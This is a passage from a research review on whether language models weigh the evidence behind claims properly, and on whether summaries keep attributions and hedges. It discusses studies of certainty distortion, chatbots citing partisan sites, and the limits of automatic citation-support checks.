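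The models thus seem to have a general signal for whether a method sounds appropriate but, in the threads, none for whether the numbers are possible. They may still represent particular flaws, since within the retention scenario alone, a probe on OLMo could identify the impossible interval almost perfectly.

Earlier versions of OLMo give some evidence about where the weakness comes from. The model already treated valid and impossible numbers almost alike before it was trained on human preferences, the stage Pradhan and Goley had suspected was the cause. Later training on problems with checkable answers made it better at telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones but barely changed its response to impossible numbers. Published statistics are nearly always possible, so training on ordinary text does little to teach a model to check them.

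### Can a prompt make models more selective?

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. Telling models to think critically about all sources had little effect. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent made some models trust the impossible numbers less, but usually lowered their trust in the valid ones by a similar amount. The third was a checklist of the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. A real user wouldn't know in advance which errors to list.

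The table gives the index with and without the checklist, when the analyst disagreed with all the others:

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
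| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the prompts produced general distrust instead of discernment is a little too pessimistic. It fits Sonnet 4.5 well, because the checklist cut that model's trust in valid statistics from 0.72 to 0.42. But the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost little trust in the valid ones. Opus 4.5 also became more selective when given the simpler request to verify the statistics, which lowered its index by 0.24 for impossible numbers and 0.05 for valid ones.

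A developer trying such a prompt should therefore measure its effect on good evidence as well as bad. If the prompt made a model discount Medisort's figure and the ministry's equally, the answers would sound more careful, but the model would be no better at weighting the figures by how well they are supported.

### Vendor claims and conflicts of interest

Some of the chat threads included a disclosure that a source had a conflict of interest. Disclosure changed the index by an average of only 0.018, toward more reliance on the analyst. Presenting a colleague as a senior partner instead of a peer had no measurable effect.

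This is only weak evidence that models ignore conflicts of interest, because the disclosures did not test this well. In the retention threads, the analyst adds that the model is the one "I built when I sourced them", which hints at a stake in the deal without stating it. In one of the disease threads, the disclosure is that the analyst's model predicted an earlier surge before the state did, which most readers would take as praise. The threads also disclosed conflicts of interest for the other sources, which are a good reason to move towards the analyst, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

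A few disclosures were clearer. In some advertising threads, an agency reported good results for a campaign and then "pitched us on doubling the retainer based on these results". The agency's position is close to Medisort's, but the published average doesn't separate these threads from the others.

The other experiments suggest that vendor claims have too much influence. A company's product page usually matches a question about the product closely, and relevance was what swayed the models in 2024. Companies can also add precise statistics, and a search may return the same press release several times if many websites copy it. These are inferences from tests of other sources. A direct test would attribute the same 30% to Medisort, to a hospital that uses the software and to an independent trial, and compare the advice a model gives the manager in each case.

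One proposal is to warn readers instead of changing the model's judgement. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) is about writing web pages so that AI systems will pick them up. It recommends that AI search tools label an answer when the evidence they cite has a significant commercial connection. To avoid false alarms, the label should depend on clear signals, such as a tracking code in an affiliate link or a tag that marks a page as sponsored. The label should also explain that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong.

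Such a label would catch paid reviews, but it would miss Medisort in the hospital article because the newspaper wasn't paid for the story and the page has no sponsorship tag. The only signal is the clause "which sells the software", so the system would have to understand the text.

### Rival sources and mixed claims in one document

In nearly all of these experiments, the sources contradict each other. Two tables give different dates of birth, or four colleagues give different figures for retention. The hospital article's claims are about different things. The ministry's 41 days and Medisort's 30% can both be true, so a model doesn't have to reject either. This difference matters more than the number of documents, since the colleagues' messages also appear in a single thread.

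Weak claims are probably easier to accept when nothing in the document contradicts them. If the article gave a figure that conflicted with Medisort's 30%, a model could infer that at least one of the two was wrong, but the article gives none. Most of the prompts in Shapira and colleagues' experiment also contained nothing that conflicted with the false claim, but the models knew the correct answer and could resist. A model that has never heard of Medisort has no such knowledge to check the 30% against.

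Real articles also mix sources that support the same conclusion. One paragraph in Wan and colleagues' collection argues that aspartame is not linked to cancer. It quotes two industry associations and also mentions regulators and a study of 100,000 adults. The paragraph has only one win rate, so a win doesn't show whether the model relied on the regulators or on an association whose members sell sweeteners.

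The direction of the results is therefore more likely to carry over than their size. A model that favours government sources in a forced choice will probably also give the ministry's claims somewhat more weight in an article, and an impressive statistic may help Medisort even without a rival. But an index of 0.66 between two retention figures can't be read as the probability that the model will recommend the software.

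Researchers could measure the weight of each claim in an article by changing one at a time. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) has a suitable measure for this. It gives models a series of earlier findings and records how far each one moves the probability of a scientific hypothesis, in *log-odds*:

weight of evidence = log(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − log(p_before / (1 − p_before))

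For example, a model reading the hospital article might give a 30% chance that the software substantially cuts waits when claim C is left out, 60% when Medisort makes the claim, and 80% when an independent trial reports the same figure instead. These numbers are invented. With natural logarithms, Medisort's claim has a weight of 1.25 and the trial's has a weight of 2.23. The model would be giving the seller's claim more than half the weight of the trial's, which is hard to justify when the article doesn't say how Medisort measured the reduction.

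## Do the grades survive when a model summarises or answers?

Even if a model judges the evidence in an article well, a hospital manager who reads its summary sees only what the model wrote. The summary can omit a claim's attribution or make the claim sound more or less certain than it did in the article.

Attribution loss and certainty distortion can happen separately. "The software may cut waits by 30%" leaves out Medisort but adds a hedge. "A small study shows that the software reduces missed appointments" mentions the study but drops both hedges. Researchers have measured certainty distortion in thousands of rewritten sentences and found that it is common. There is less evidence on attribution loss, mainly examples and error rates that also cover other mistakes.

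### Opinions that become plain statements

Hagar and colleagues' TikTok test, in which a senator's opinion turned into a plain statement, imitated the research a reporter might do for a long article. It used 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. The five questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for banning TikTok to a request for the arguments in one court case, with page numbers for the testimony. The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

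One of them then checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence for *hallucinations*, plausible statements that the documents don't support:

| Tool, mid-2025 | How it used the documents | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Retrieved passages | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Read all of them in the prompt | 40% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieved passages and cited them | 13% | 3 |

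Overall, 12 of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. These figures cover every kind of hallucination, not just lost attribution. A few errors were invented quotations, and in one case ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document didn't mention. The models rarely got names or numbers wrong. More often they added unsupported descriptions of a document, such as that its author wrote it for a general audience, or turned somebody's view into a general statement, as with the senator's opinion.

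NotebookLM's lower rate suggests that citing passages helps, but the rate comes from only 15 answers, and two more faulty ones would have doubled it. NotebookLM also lost attributions in the same way as the other tools, even though its answers linked to the documents. A link to a hearing transcript shows where a sentence came from, but the reader has to open it to learn that the sentence was one senator's view. Hagar and colleagues describe their results as directional, which is fair given that they had one topic and one annotator.

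### News questions put to AI assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is a much larger study of answers to everyday questions. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 core questions came from real audiences, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

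The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants.

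The journalists also rated whether each answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact. Significant failures on this were less common than the other three problems, but some questions made them more likely. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Contested questions are also where readers most need to know who holds a view.

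In one answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France programme as a news source. It also took a claim about the meaning of the gesture from a Wikipedia page, without linking to it. That page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and cites a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Gemini credited Wikipedia without saying whose view the claim was, much like a summary that credits a newspaper for what an anonymous official told a news agency.

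The broadcasters have a stake in the findings. They compete with AI assistants for audiences, they rated answers that drew on their own reporting, and they want regulators to act. Their published examples let outsiders check some of the judgements, but a reader should know about this stake before relying on the 45% figure.

The figures are also old for this field, because the answers date from May and June 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen by then, from 51% in the first round of research to 37% in the second. The press release from EBU (2025) mentions looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to be available as of December 2026. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

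In a more recent test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer could fail for leaning towards one party or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The 90% therefore shows that news answers still had serious problems in 2026, but it doesn't measure how often they lost an attribution.

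Chatbots failed less often than search engines in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates, so some chatbots apparently used a weak source without presenting its claims as true.

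### A named source with an undisclosed interest

Even when an answer names its source, readers may not learn what that source stands to gain. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit of seven chatbots that analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published in *Politico* in September 2026. Of 168 answers to questions about elections, 81 (48%) cited at least one website that looks like a local newspaper but belongs to a political network. Only one answer labelled a cited site as partisan.

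The rate ranged from 29% of answers for Grok to 71% for ChatGPT. In 13 of the 168 answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site, though other links sometimes appeared below.

These answers kept the attribution but left out the source's interest in the claim, as if a summary wrote "Medisort says" for readers who assume that Medisort is a patients' charity. A model summarising the hospital article only has to keep the clause "which sells the software", but a partisan site may have no such clause to keep. Readers can't tell from the names that *The Alaska Independent* belongs to American Independent Media, or that *The Alaska Navigator* belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A real local news outlet, the *Juneau Independent*, reported who was behind the two sites. To include that information, a chatbot would have had to find the report or keep its own list of owners.

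*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT included them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. This suggests that a company can keep some of these sites out of its answers without knowing who runs them. If a chatbot cites one, it could at least say that the site doesn't disclose its owner.

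The 48% probably overstates how often an ordinary election question leads to a partisan site, because the questions involved twelve sites that NewsGuard had chosen. NewsGuard also has a financial stake in the result, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and people are more likely to pay if they believe that chatbots hide this information. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit independently. Still, the finding that only one answer called a site partisan is harder to dispute than the citation rate, because it is easy to check whether an answer does so.

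### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues measured certainty distortion directly. If c is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one rewrite is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain and negative when it sounds less certain. The *certainty distortion rate* is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, and 30 come out more certain, 15 less certain and 55 unchanged. The rate is 45%, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

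No instrument can measure c from a sentence. Belem and colleagues tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave uniformly high scores and missed small changes. So they estimated δ with the model judge described earlier, which compares the two texts.

People agreed only weakly with one another on these comparisons, which affects how to read the results. If the judge sometimes reports a difference where there is none, the distortion rate will be too high. But random mistakes of that kind should fall about equally in both directions, so a clear imbalance between rises and falls is better evidence of distortion than the total.

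The original texts were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences were there because they contained a hedge or a similar marker. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a different reader, as a *New York Times* report for the scientific findings and in simple language for a patient for the radiology sentences. This table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty:

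| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Even when asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty of at least 37.5% of the scientific findings. Four of the five models did better when they simplified radiology sentences for patients than when they paraphrased them, so writing for a lay reader doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

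Small changes in wording were enough to alter a radiologist's meaning. One radiologist described a cloudy area in the lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and the rewrite changed this to a sign of "a strong likelihood" of pneumonia. Another wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. The rewrite changed this to a normal-sized heart, which is easier to read but leaves out that the size is close to the limit.

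### More often up than down

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions on the scientific findings, where they raised and lowered it about equally often. On the radiology sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. GPT-5.4 nano had the strongest upward bias there, raising certainty three times as often as it lowered it, although its total rate of changes was low.

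Part of an upward bias could arise because hedged sentences have more room to become more certain than firm ones do. If most of the original texts were hedged, even a careless but unbiased model would raise certainty more often than it lowered it. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty originals. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the hedged originals, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the firm ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also made about 20% of the firm statements even firmer.

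Human journalists also change the certainty of research findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which the media reported around 30% of findings more strongly than the original research did. Their own judge detected a change in 23.9% of human-written news texts, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the models' news versions of the same findings.

They warn that this is not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole articles for publication, perhaps after talking to the researchers, rather than rewriting single sentences on request. The result still makes it unlikely that the models were only reproducing the average level of distortion in human science news, but it doesn't establish that models are worse than journalists at reporting science.

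### Larger models

One might expect larger models to keep certainty intact. Belem and colleagues tested this for news rewriting, where distortion was highest. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
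| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models overstated findings much less often than Haiku did, but understated them about as often. The largest GPT-5.4 model understated findings twice as often as it overstated them. Exaggeration is therefore only part of the problem, because understatement also misleads readers. If a summary of the hospital article said that the average wait "may be around 41 days", the manager would trust the article's best-supported number less than they should.

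The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger Claude and Gemini models are also newer versions. Only the GPT-5.4 models share a version, and the middle-sized one did best. Belem and colleagues also used that model as their judge, so it may have scored its own style higher. But an older classifier put the three GPT models in the same order, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result. On radiology paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. All of these models now have successors, so the rates for today's best models could be lower.

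### Repeated rewriting

A text may pass through a model several times. For example, a clinic's software might summarise a radiology report for the patient's record, draft a referral letter from the record, and then rewrite the letter in plain language. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, but radiology sentences kept becoming more certain with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed under 15% for every model except Llama 3.3, so the later errors didn't cancel out the earlier ones.

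Radiology reports contain about three times as many markers of uncertainty per word as the scientific findings do. This may be why certainty kept rising, since a hedge that survives the first paraphrase can still disappear in the third. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. It also used the same model and the same instruction at every step, while a real clinic would probably mix tools and tasks.

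A model should write each new version from the original document, if it is still available, rather than from the previous summary, because a model that receives only "the software reduces missed appointments" cannot restore the "may" that was in the original.

### Whole documents

The rates above are for single sentences. Belem and colleagues also had models summarise, paraphrase or simplify whole texts, using 500 abstracts of academic papers and the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge had to match each claim in the original with its counterpart in the new text, if there was one, and then compare the two.

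The rates were lower, at 15–25% of claims in the abstracts and 2–5% of sentences in the radiology reports. For the abstracts, the upward bias was stronger than with single sentences. Depending on the model, claims became more certain 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they became less certain.

A lower rate per claim can still leave few summaries free of errors. If each claim has a 20% chance of distortion, independently of the others, the chance that a summary with ten claims contains at least one distorted claim is:

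1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The rate also covers only claims that reappear in the new text. If a summary reports that the software helped but drops the sentence about the small sample, the judge has nothing to compare that sentence with. Belem and colleagues treat these results as initial evidence, because they checked the matching method on only 160 constructed examples and not against people's judgements.

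### Claims that become broader

A summary can also keep every hedge and still claim too much, for example by turning a tentative result from one eye clinic into an equally tentative claim about hospitals in general. This is *overgeneralisation*, which changes what a claim is about but not how sure it sounds. A research summary can do this by changing the patients or the outcome, or by presenting what happened in a study as what happens in general.

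Measures of certainty can miss a paraphrase that claims more than the original supports. One scientific finding in Belem and colleagues' collection is that only teenagers whose school day begins at 8:30 or later spend long enough in bed, on average, to be able to sleep for eight hours. A model paraphrased this as saying that only those teenagers "typically get enough rest". The judge rated the two sentences as equally certain, which is defensible, since neither has a hedge. But the original is about time in bed, and a teenager can lie awake for much of it, so it does not support the paraphrase's claim about sleep.

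A check for overgeneralisation therefore needs its own questions, such as whether the summary is about the same people, places and outcomes as the source. These are probably easier to answer consistently than whether one sentence sounds more confident than another, because the answers are usually in the text.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for the scientific findings, one after another. The first told the model to keep the meaning, the second not to add unsupported content, and the third not to change how certain the text sounds.

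With all three instructions, the average distortion rate over the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty by similar proportions, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The third removed most of this bias. With all three in place, 19.4% of paraphrases were more certain than the original, and about as many were less certain.

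Averaging makes that result look better than it is, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a summary makes Medisort's 30% sound firmer and the ministry's 41 days sound shakier by the same amount. The average change is zero, but the manager now has the wrong impression of both figures. A developer who tracks only the average would conclude that the prompt had solved the problem, although roughly 40% of the rewrites were still distorted. The share of claims whose certainty changed at all is a better measure.

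Having models hedge more in general would not help either, because a hedge has to apply to a particular claim and reflect that claim's source. A reader learns nothing about Medisort's figure from a remark that hospital waiting times are a complex issue. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared argumentative essays by people and by models and found that the models' essays contained about twice as many phrases that merely sound hesitant.

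Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, or training models on rewrites that preserve it. They did not test either idea.

### Why the strength of a claim gets lost

Models often drop a hedge such as "may" because they assign a higher probability to wording without it. The randomness with which they normally choose words does not explain the loss. When Belem and colleagues removed that randomness by making the models always pick the most likely next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes were towards greater certainty.

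They also tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe. They asked the model how strongly it supported or opposed each scientific finding, and compared the answer with the change in certainty. The two were not meaningfully related (a correlation of about −0.1).

*Compression* is a more plausible cause. "Medisort says" and "may" add no new facts about the software, so a model might cut them to shorten the text. But when Belem and colleagues controlled for length and compared texts of matching length, length did not fully explain the distortion. Compression may still contribute, especially in short summaries. Whether it causes attribution loss is an open question, because Hagar and colleagues varied the number of documents and how specific the questions were, but not the length of the answers. Researchers could test this by asking a model for summaries of the hospital article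 in 30, 60 and 120 words and counting how many of the sources appear in each.

Some evidence supports *journalistic style* as an explanation. Distortion rose by 5 to 27 points when the models had to write like a newspaper instead of paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the largest increases, adopted phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own "We find". Models may have learned from science journalism that a news report sounds confident, and from radiology reports that a diagnosis comes with qualifications, which would fit the lower distortion rates for radiology. However, style can't be the whole explanation, since 37.5% to 64% of the plain paraphrases were also distorted.

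The third candidate is *preference training*, since raters may prefer a decisive answer to a qualified one. Belem and colleagues cite work by Zhou and others on question answering, where models began to favour confident wording after this kind of training, and the preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty. The models in that work answered questions rather than rewriting texts, so it doesn't show that the same training removes hedges from summaries. Llama 3.3 is a reason for doubt because it made radiology sentences less certain more often than more certain, even though, like the other four models, it had been trained to follow instructions after pre-training.

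It would be fairly easy to test directly whether preference training makes models drop hedges, because some developers publish versions of the same model from before and after that training, as with the OLMo models that Pradhan and Goley examined. If the later version dropped more hedges from the same radiology sentences, with the length of the rewrites held constant, preference training would be the likely cause. If both versions dropped them equally often, the cause would have to be an earlier stage, most likely the text the model first learned from.

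## Do citation checks notice when a grade is lost?

Developers can catch some lost attributions and hedges before anyone reads a summary, but only if they check for them. The most common check measures *citation support*, which is whether a cited passage backs the statement that cites it. Researchers designed such checks mainly to catch invented facts. Dropping "Medisort says" is a different fault, because the remaining statement does appear in the article. A summary that has lost most of its grades can therefore get full marks or fail, depending on how strictly the checker judges support.

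### The "According to P" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave support a precise definition, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree with this sentence:

According to *P*, *s*.

The reader first has to work out what the statement means in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. If the passage gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, the statement passes, because a reader can calculate his age from the two dates.

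In the experiments, trained raters first read only the model's output and decided whether they could understand it. Then they saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because people tend to forgive unclear writing when they can look up what it means.

Under the instructions, a single unsupported detail fails the whole answer, such as "late 1904" when the document says only that a subway opened in 1904. Misleading wording and missing context also count as failures, and raters should consider whether the source's author would accept the statement as accurate. But raters must ignore whether the source is trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate question. A summary that attributes the 30% to Medisort would therefore pass, however weak the company's evidence is.

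On 200 news articles, a system that copied whole sentences passed 99.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for one that wrote its own. Highlights written by the journalists passed only 54.1% of the time, partly because they included facts that weren't in the article, such as a football team's place in the league. Copying whole sentences also preserves any attribution inside them, so a summary that copies claim C keeps "Medisort" and "which sells the software".

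### Does "Medisort says waits fall" support "waits fall"?

Logically, the first sentence doesn't entail the second, because Medisort could make the claim and be wrong. Some other verbs do commit the writer to the claim. A newspaper that writes "the ministry discovered that waits had fallen" is also asserting that they fell, but if it writes "says" instead of "discovered", it takes no position.

The AIS test is less clear-cut, because people use "according to the newspaper" in two ways. Some would accept "According to the article, the software cuts waits by 30%" because the figure is printed there. A stricter reader would attribute the figure to Medisort, since the article only reports what the company said. The definition allows both readings, because whoever applies the test chooses how confident the reader has to be.

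One example in the raters' instructions leans towards the looser reading. A news article reports that convicted murderer Nikko Jenkins tried to carve "666" into his forehead but used a mirror, so the numbers came out backwards. Further down, it credits the website Omaha.com, which reported that Jenkins had told his attorney about it by phone. The summary leaves out both the website and the phone call, but the instructions still rate it fully attributable.

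That rating is defensible because the article states the incident as fact before it gives the source. Claim C is a harder case because the newspaper never asserts that the software works. Still, a rater who learned from this example might conclude that a summary can always drop a source.

Two of the researchers also rated 50 outputs from each of two tasks, and they were stricter than the trained raters in ambiguous cases. Most of the disagreements between the two groups about support concerned names, such as whether "Adams" in a document was John Adams, so we can't tell from them how either group treats reported speech.

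### One summary, three scores

The choice of reading makes a large difference to the score. This summary of the hospital article keeps the attribution of claim A and states the other four claims flatly:

> (A) Health ministry figures put the average hospital wait at 41 days. (B) The ministry will cancel its software contract. (C) Medisort's software cuts waits by 30%. (D) About 2 million patients are affected each year. (E) The software reduces missed appointments.

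A lenient support check passes a claim if the article contains the same information, whoever provided it and however cautiously. A grade check passes a claim only if the summary's readers can tell what kind of backing it has and how certain the original sounded. A strict reader of the AIS test comes out in between:

| Claim | Lenient support check | Strict "According to P" | Grade check |
|---|---|---|---|
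| A: 41-day wait | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: contract will end | Pass | Fail, unnamed source missing | Fail |
| C: waits fall by 30% | Pass | Fail, Medisort's role as source missing | Fail |
| D: 2 million patients | Pass | Pass | Fail, no sign that it is unsourced |
| E: fewer missed appointments | Pass | Fail, study and hedges missing | Fail |
| Total | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Claim D is the most debatable. The article states the 2 million figure without a source, so the summary represents the article accurately and the strict AIS reader accepts the claim. Claim D fails the grade check because the summary's readers can't tell that the article gave no source. A developer who finds this rule too demanding could apply it only to important or disputable numbers.

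AIS normally uses one verdict for the whole output, so the strict reader would fail this whole summary. That verdict is correct, but a developer can't tell from it which sentences to repair. Rashkin and colleagues also tried rating each sentence separately, which took about a minute longer per summary and was about as accurate.

### Automatic checks

Even experienced raters needed more than four minutes per news summary, so developers who check thousands of outputs use software. An *entailment* model predicts whether a reader who accepts one text must also accept another. To check a summary, a developer supplies the article as the first text and a statement from the summary as the second. Rashkin and colleagues considered these models a reasonable start for outputs that stay close to their source, but less suitable for free rewriting or long documents.

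Many newer checks ask a model judge the same yes-or-no question. Both kinds of check make a fair number of mistakes. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, AttributionBench, on which even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task had a macro-F1 of about 80%.

A newer paper, *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026), tested judges against human labels for answers and news summaries in languages other than English. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good outputs a judge accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. When asked directly, a large Qwen3 model averaged 77% on answers and 70% on summaries. These averages rose to 82% and 75% when the model answered a list of narrower questions and a small model trained on English examples combined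 the scores.

Errors at this rate matter most when faults are rare. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of good claims and 80% of bad ones, and checks 100 claims of which 10 are bad. It flags 8 of the bad claims and 18 of the good ones, so the share of its flags that are right is:

8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 0.31

These accuracy figures also combine every kind of error. A checker could reach 80% by catching invented names and numbers while accepting every statement that leaves out who made the claim. Developers can test for this by giving the checker "Medisort says waits fall by 30%" as the source and "waits fall by 30%" as the statement, then repeating the test with other speakers and with verbs such as "claims" and "discovered". Some statements should keep the attribution, to make sure the checker doesn't reject everything.

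### Claim splitters that drop the speaker

Many systems split a long answer into short claims before checking it. "Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%" might become "Medisort sells the software" and "Medisort says the software cuts waits by 30%". A splitter that aims for plain facts might instead write the second claim as "The software cuts waits by 30%".

After the split, a summary that attributes the figure to Medisort and one that states it without a source both produce the same short claim. A lenient judge passes both and a strict judge fails both, so even a perfect judge can't detect the lost attribution.

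At least one current splitter removes attributions on purpose. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) instruct a model to remove phrases such as "according to" and "studies show" when it extracts a report's conclusions, but to keep every hedge, number and limit on scope. This suits their aim of finding conclusions that are too strong for their evidence. A system built to catch attribution loss would instead need to keep the attribution in every short claim.

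### What citation checks find in practice

Onweller and colleagues ran one of the larger recent tests of citations. They gave 14 models research questions to answer with web search, then applied three checks to each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the cited statement. Model judges made the last two decisions. The results for six of the models were:

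| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link will therefore nearly always find a page on the right subject, and may wrongly assume that it supports the claim. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. All of these models now have successors.

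Some of the failures may come from the method, because the system applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. A statement that fails may also be true, since the check only compares it with the cited page.

The scores may overstate how well evidential grades are preserved, though. The fact check covers facts, numbers, dates and assertions but, as Onweller and colleagues describe it, not who made a claim or how certain they were. The claim that Medisort's software cuts waits by 30%, stated without qualification, would probably pass because the number appears on the page.

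Two projects give very different estimates of how many claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, are unsupported. Researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the overviews into 98,020 small claims, and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them. Oumi, an AI start-up, checked 4,876 claims from overviews on a set of factual questions and found that 33% were unsupported. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that this question set contains errors. The two projects used different questions and probably different standards of support, so the gap doesn't show that the overviews got better or worse.

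Oumi's breakdown also separates whether the cited pages supported a claim from whether the overview answered the question correctly. Unsupported claims in overviews with correct answers made up 29% of all claims, and supported claims in overviews with wrong answers made up another 4%.

### Good pages and weak claims

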